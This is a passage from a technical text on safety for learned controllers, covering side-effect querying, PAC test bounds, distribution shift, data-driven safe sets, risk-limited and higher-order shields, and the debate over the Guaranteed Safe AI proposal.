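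Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that it does not cause any sufficiently simple kind of event unless a mentor has caused it before. The mentor only needs to know one safe action at a time and does not have to recognise every dangerous one. However, the true environment must again be among the candidates, and the method builds on an ideal agent that cannot be computed exactly.

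### Asking before acting

At the junction with three exits, the robot only needs to ask whether it may go left. If the answer is yes, it goes left. If the answer is no, only candidate B remains, and the robot can go straight on or right. A question is useful only if the candidates disagree about its answer and the answer could change what the controller does.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, developed a method for choosing which side effects to ask the user about. The agent sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It follows the worst-case rule by treating the uncertain ones as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

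In their example, a robot has to reach a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The other routes require opening a door, and two of them also require moving a box. The method first finds the best route assuming the robot may change anything, then forbids changes to the features that this route affects and searches again. Repeating this finds every feature that could matter. The robot never needs to ask the user about a third box or an outside door, because no best route would affect them, whatever the user answered.

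If the robot may ask only once, about a fixed number of features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the carpet route takes 5 steps, moving box 1 and opening the door takes 7, moving box 2 and opening the door takes 8, opening only the door takes 10, and a route that changes nothing takes 12. The robot may ask about two features:

| Question | Worst case for this question | Steps lost |
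|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Box 1 and the door are allowed, so it takes 10 steps instead of 7 | 3 |
| Carpet and box 1 | Box 1 and the door are allowed, so it takes 12 steps instead of 7 | 5 |
| Door and box 1 | The carpet is allowed, so it takes 12 steps instead of 5 | 7 |

The remaining pairs lose at least 5 steps, so the robot should ask about the carpet and the door.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random grids with ten carpets each. It always found the best question, as exhaustive search did, but in much less time. A simpler method that greedily adds features to the question did nearly as well for short questions. The difference was greatest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features, and the choice hardly mattered when it could ask about almost all of them.

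A badly chosen question cannot make the robot unsafe, because every feature the user has not released stays forbidden. The designer can therefore choose questions using rough approximations and still rely on the worst-case rule to choose actions. A robot that starts with no safe plan needs a different kind of questioning. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case, with the aim of asking about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

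Asking the user still relies on a complete list of features and on the user knowing the consequences of each answer. Zhang and colleagues mention a household robot that leaves a door open and lets the cat escape. If the robot asks only whether it may leave the door open, a user who has forgotten about the cat may well say yes.

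## What can be guaranteed about the finished controller

A designer who has filled a gap in the requirement will want to call the resulting controller "safe". The word can stand for at least five different statements:

| Statement | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for the written part | SynthLearn's arbiter satisfies its core formula on every run | Every clause that nobody wrote down |
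| Safe if the oracle is right | S⁴ stops when the oracle accepts its controller | Wrong answers from the oracle |
| Safe for every requirement that fits the data | A robot avoids each cell that any remaining map forbids | Errors in the data, and requirements the learner never considered |
| Safe with probability at least 1 − δ | The Bayesian bound keeps the true theory on its shortlist | The remaining δ, and the assumptions behind it |
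| Safe on average | A constrained policy keeps its expected cost within a budget | Single runs, which may cost far more |

Some methods combine two of these. CoCoRL's controller is safe for every set of linear costs that fits the demonstrations, but only on average.

"Safe with probability 1 − δ" and "safe on average" can describe very different risks. Suppose one controller relies on a learned rule that has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and a wrong rule makes every run crash in every car that uses it. Another controller has the right rule but crashes in 5 per cent of its runs. Both have a 5 per cent chance of crashing on the next run. Over 100 independent runs, however, the first has a 95 per cent chance of never crashing, while the second has a 0.6 per cent chance.

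### Random tests in place of a conjecture query

A conjecture query asks whether all runs of a controller are acceptable. When nobody can answer that, Bloem and colleagues suggest testing a large number of random runs instead. They note that this gives *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning rather than exact learning. "Approximately correct" means that the controller's failure rate is below some limit ε, and "probably" means that a worse controller passes the tests with probability at most δ.

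If a controller fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most δ for every p ≥ ε if

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2,996 tests. If the controller passes all of them, the designer can exclude a failure rate of 0.001 or more at 95 per cent confidence. This means that a controller with such a rate would pass all the tests at most 5 per cent of the time, not that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 0.001.

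A low failure rate can still produce failures in regular use. At a rate of 0.001 per run, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the rate must be about 0.00001, and the designer would need roughly 300,000 tests without a failure to show that the rate is that low.

The number of tests also grows if the learner makes several attempts. When a controller fails a test, the learner changes it and needs fresh tests, because a controller adjusted to pass the old tests will pass them whatever its failure rate. S⁴ needed at most nine conjectures in the published experiments. If the designer divides the 5 per cent equally among nine conjectures, each needs 5,193 tests, for a total of about 47,000.

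The tester must also recognise every failure. If the tester misses half of them at random, 2,996 runs with no observed failures rule out only failure rates of 0.002 or higher. Failures that would have occurred after a test ended also go uncounted.

Random tests are weakest against an environment that chooses its inputs deliberately. Suppose a controller fails only after one sequence of 20 yes-or-no inputs. If the test inputs are random, the sequence comes up about once in a million runs, and 2,996 tests have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. An attacker who knows the sequence can cause the failure every time. The PAC guarantee therefore applies only to inputs like those in the tests, not to whatever the environment does.

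### A new controller visits new states

Tests of one controller may be a poor guide to how another will perform, even on the same roads. Suppose the old controller drives over a mountain pass in one run out of 2,000 and always crashes there. Its failure rate is 0.0005, and it has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 2,996 tests. A new controller that takes the pass on every trip would crash every time. Statisticians call such a change in the situations a system meets *distribution shift*.

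The old tests bound the new controller's failure rate if the two controllers behave similarly enough. If no run is more than w times as probable under the new controller as under the old one, the new failure rate is at most w times the old rate. In the example, w is 2,000, so the bound is 1, which any failure rate satisfies. If the new controller can enter states that the old one never visited, no finite w exists.

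Small changes to a controller can also add up over a run. Suppose the new controller has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance, at each of 100 steps, of choosing a different action than the old one would. Then the runs differ with probability at most 0.01, and an old failure rate of 0.001 becomes at most 0.011. If the chance at each step is instead 1 in 100, the bound on the failure rate exceeds 1, so it no longer limits how often the new controller can fail.

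Methods that learn a constraint and then train a controller on it are particularly prone to this problem. A controller trained for speed tends to take any fast route that the constraint wrongly allows. A learned constraint that is wrong in 1 per cent of the recorded states can therefore cause a violation in every run of the new controller.

### Computing a safe set from data

The same difficulty arises when a designer uses the same data to choose a set of safe states and to certify it. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) deals with this for a plant with unknown dynamics. The designer knows which states count as failure but can learn where actions lead only from recorded transitions.

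They look for a *probabilistic controlled invariant set*. From every state in such a set, some policy keeps the system inside it for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The computation resembles the backward search in a safety game:

1. Start with a candidate set Ω, and give each state in it the value 1.
2. Go back one step. For each state and action, use the data to estimate the expected value of the next state, and subtract a margin for statistical error.
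3. Give each state in Ω the value of its best action, and repeat until all N steps are done.
4. Keep the states whose value is still at least 1 − ε.

Each step back has a small chance of a statistical error that the margin doesn't cover. With five steps and a chance of 0.01 for each, all five estimates are sound with probability at least 0.95.

This guarantee holds for a set Ω that the designer fixed in advance. But to find an invariant set, the program has to repeat the procedure until no more states drop out, so the data determine which set it ends up with. The danger is that a worthless set may pass by chance. If 20 worthless sets each have a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

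Hashimoto and colleagues therefore collect two independent sets of data. They use one to find a candidate and the other only to certify it. The certification runs must start from fresh resets and follow a fixed policy that doesn't depend on what the learner has found so far. Each later update of the shield needs new certification data.

The paper's theorem limits the chance of certifying a bad set, which is different from the chance that a certified set is bad. Suppose the program proposes 100 sets, of which only two are good, and certifies bad ones 5 per cent of the time. About five bad sets will pass, so most of the certificates will be wrong. The guarantee also depends on the horizon N. The paper's online algorithms are written for N = 1, so the guarantee covers only the next step, and small risks can still add up over a longer run.

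Hashimoto and colleagues tested their shield on a modified version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. They trained two kinds of learner, DQN and SARSA, with 30 random seeds each:

| Learner | Runs without any violation | Seeds that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without a shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN with the shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
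| SARSA without a shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA with the shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

They suggest that SARSA reached the goal less often because the shield kept the car from building up some of the momentum it needs. The safety results are good, but 30 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates of about 9.5 per cent or more, at 95 per cent confidence.

The experiment also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes a *linear MDP*, in which every transition probability is a weighted sum of known features that vary smoothly with the state. The simulated car moves deterministically, so the probability of landing in a given region jumps from 0 to 1 as the starting state changes, which no sum of smooth features can match exactly. The programs also used a hand-tuned margin instead of one derived from a confidence level. The results are therefore evidence that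 the shield works on this problem, but they don't test its certificate.

### Adding up errors in the requirement and the model

A controller may depend on both a learned requirement and a learned model of the plant. Suppose the requirement has at most a 0.05 chance of allowing something the true requirement forbids, and the model has at most a 0.01 chance of leaving out something the plant can do. If neither error occurs, the backward computation gives a safe controller. The chance that at least one occurs is at most the sum, 0.06, so the controller is safe with probability at least 0.94.

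This is the *union bound*, and it holds even if the two errors tend to occur together. If they are independent, the exact figure is 0.9405, so assuming independence barely improves the guarantee.

Both figures must refer to the whole requirement and the whole model. A classifier that labels 95 per cent of states correctly mislabels the rest, so its probability of being wrong in this sense is 1, not 0.05, and the controller may enter a mislabelled state.

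The designer should also keep errors in learning separate from the risk of each run. Suppose the controller has a 0.02 chance of failing in each run even when the requirement and the model are right. The chance of a failure within ten runs is then at most 0.06 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.26. The 0.06 chance of a learning error counts only once because all ten runs share the same requirement and model.

### What a shield inherits

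The car in front of the wall shows what happens when a shield inherits a mistake from a learned requirement.

Suppose the learner places the wall one cell too far away, so that the shield treats only d ≤ −1 as failure. The shield then allows the car to enter (3,3), where a crash is already unavoidable. Even if the car brakes to (1,2) and then to (0,1), it hits the wall, although the shield permitted every move.

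If the learner instead places the wall one cell too close, the shield forbids d = 1. The car can then no longer complete the task of stopping one cell from the wall. A car already parked there has no permitted action, and somebody has to decide what the shield does in that case.

Excessive strictness can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. A shield that brakes hard for a nonexistent obstacle may cause a collision with the lorry behind if the learned requirement doesn't cover following traffic. Deliberately erring on the strict side protects only against the hazards that the requirement covers.

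### Shields that allow a small risk

Heck and colleagues use a small example to prove that a shield cannot always be both safe and as permissive as possible once the requirement allows some risk. An agent goes down one of two roads with equal probability. Each road has a safe action and a fatal one, and the requirement allows a failure probability of 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action on the left road and the safe one on the right is acceptable, and so is the reverse. But a shield that allows both policies also allows one that takes the fatal action on both roads, which always fails.

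When the agent is on the left road and proposes the fatal action, the shield has no record of what the agent would have done on the right road. Blocking the action may interfere with an acceptable policy, but allowing it on both roads makes failure certain.

Heck and colleagues describe several ways to respond. An optimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible elsewhere. It never interferes with an acceptable policy, but in the example it allows both fatal actions. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst and blocks both. A *saturated* shield might allow the fatal action on one of the roads, at which point allowing anything more would break the limit.

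Both the offline and online versions approach a saturated shield by starting with a strict one and adding permissions one at a time, checking after each that the total risk stays within the limit. The offline version takes proposed permissions from a log, and the online version collects them from the agent's own runs.

The online version can update only after a run ends. If it updated at every step, it could permit the fatal action on the left road when the agent was there, since that permission alone is within the limit. In another run, it could do the same on the right. The procedure as a whole would always fail, even though each individual shield would be safe.

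The experiments compared these shields with a *δ-shield*, a common design that blocks an action if it raises the risk too much in a single step. (This δ is a setting of the shield and has nothing to do with the confidence level above.) The table shows the results for an agent that ignores safety:

| Shield | Power management, limit 0.01: failure probability | Actions allowed | Delivery drone, limit 0.2: failure probability | Actions allowed |
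|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0 | 77.1% | 0 | 20.7% |
| δ-shield | 0.479 | nearly all | 0.240 | nearly all |
| Online | 0.010 | 79.0% | 0.160 | 53.8% |
| Offline | 0.010 | 79.2% | 0.200 | 65.6% |

On the power management task, the δ-shield's failure probability was almost fifty times the limit, the same as with no shield. The new shields stayed within the limit on both tasks. They allowed more than twice as many actions as the classical shield on the drone task, but gained only about two percentage points on power management.

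All of these shields need the exact transition probabilities. Heck and colleagues say their shields could be combined with learned models that have formal guarantees of accuracy. The union bound would then add the model's chance of error to the total.

### Rules about several successive states

A shield may also enforce a rule perfectly and still allow harm because the rule applies to each moment separately. A car that stops just in front of a wall satisfies "never hit the wall", but the braking may injure its passengers. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) build shields for rules about speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

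With positions recorded once per tick, speed is the difference between two successive positions, acceleration depends on three, and jerk on four. In general, a rule of order k depends on k + 1 successive states. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield can enforce such a rule if it stores the last k states, including the current one, because the proposed action supplies the next one. They also show that less memory is sometimes not enough. In their example, the environment reveals one bit and the system passes through a corridor of identical cells. The controller must then repeat the bit, but a shield that stores one state too few no longer has it.

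Adding such a rule can change which states are doomed. In the earlier example, a car that can stop from speed 3 in one step is safe everywhere outside the wall. If a comfort rule limits changes in speed to at most 1 per step, (1,2), (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3) are doomed, just as they are for a car with weak brakes.

The straightforward way to build the shield is to treat each sequence of k + 1 states as a single state and solve an ordinary safety game, but the computation required grows quickly. Cano and colleagues save time by storing only k states and solving the rules in order. For instance, a sequence that already breaks the speed limit needs no check for acceleration.

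They tested these methods on a simulated vehicle on a two-dimensional grid. On a 40-by-40 grid, the ordinary method took 39.7 seconds, storing fewer states reduced this to 1.92 seconds, and solving the rules in order reduced it to 1.37 seconds. On one 540-by-120 grid, only the last method finished within a minute. When the vehicle could move faster on the same grid, with looser limits, none of the methods finished within a minute. Solving the rules in order took slightly longer than the direct method on some problems where the early rules excluded few sequences.

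These shields need a finite grid, a known model of how the vehicle moves, and somebody to write the limits. A learner that has to infer the limits from demonstrations cannot express a limit on acceleration if it only constrains single positions, however many demonstrations it has. It must consider sequences of positions, or include speed and acceleration among its features.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

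*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes applying this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. Its approach combines a *world model*, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. In a safety game, these correspond to the transitions, the failure set and the backward computation.

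The main objection is that nobody can fully specify harm. A specification might forbid an AI system from releasing a toxin or disabling a power station, but people can be harmed in countless other ways, many of which depend on context. A proof that the system meets the specification doesn't rule out these other harms. Designers overlook clauses even when specifying arbiters, for which they know all the possible inputs and outputs.

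One reply is that a specification need not cover all harm if the system has a narrow job. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model doesn't have to be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. This is convincing for a controller that steers a rocket, but less convincing for an assistant that writes software and sends messages, because the assistant's effects depend on what other people do with its output.

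The guarantee can also account for uncertainty about the specification. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows a single specification, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them. With a set, the guarantee can be that the controller is safe for every requirement that fits the data. With a distribution, it can resemble the Bayesian bound. Neither guarantee protects against a harm that all the specifications overlook.

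A designer can also forbid every effect that nobody has approved, but this covers unlisted harms only if the world model represents the effects that cause them. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model include all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen. However, the more the model overestimates, the fewer actions the controller is allowed to take.

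Building the world model may be as hard as writing the specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". It also describes a more modest approach, in which researchers extract parts of what an AI system has learned and turn them into verified code. It gives the example of a physicist who could typically program a rocket steering algorithm she had discovered, but not the procedure she uses to recognise her mother. Specifications are limited in the same way, since it is much easier to say where a rocket should go than to define what counts as a picture of somebody's mother.

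The 2026 results on shields are for small systems. The largest model in the experiments by Heck and colleagues has about 87,000 states, and Hashimoto and colleagues control a car with two state variables and three actions. In both cases the researchers wrote the safety requirement themselves. The follow-up by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, also from 2026, addresses more general AI systems, but its guarantee is only relative to an ideal posterior. These results support the proposal for small systems with clear requirements, but they don't answer the objection about harm in general, because none of them required a specification of such harm.

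### Rules about quantities that nobody measured

Some requirements cannot be learned from any amount of data. Suppose a delivery robot carries vaccines that spoil above 8 °C, and the log of earlier trips contains only positions and speeds. All the trips took place in cool weather, so the drivers never had to do anything differently to protect the vaccines. The log is therefore consistent both with a requirement that limits only the robot's speed and with one that also limits the temperature of its cargo.

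The log is equally probable under both candidate requirements, so by Bayes' rule their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior, however many trips the log covers. Any procedure that uses only the log will certify a controller that ignores temperature equally often, whichever requirement is true. If it certifies such a controller at most 5 per cent of the time when the temperature matters, it also does so at most 5 per cent of the time when the temperature doesn't matter.

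An unmeasured quantity may still affect the data. If some trips had been in summer, the drivers might have avoided sunny streets. A learner could then infer that those streets were forbidden. That rule would keep the vaccines cool on the same routes but fail in a van with a broken refrigerator. Adding a thermometer would let the learner distinguish this rule from a temperature limit, but somebody has to suspect that temperature matters before installing one.
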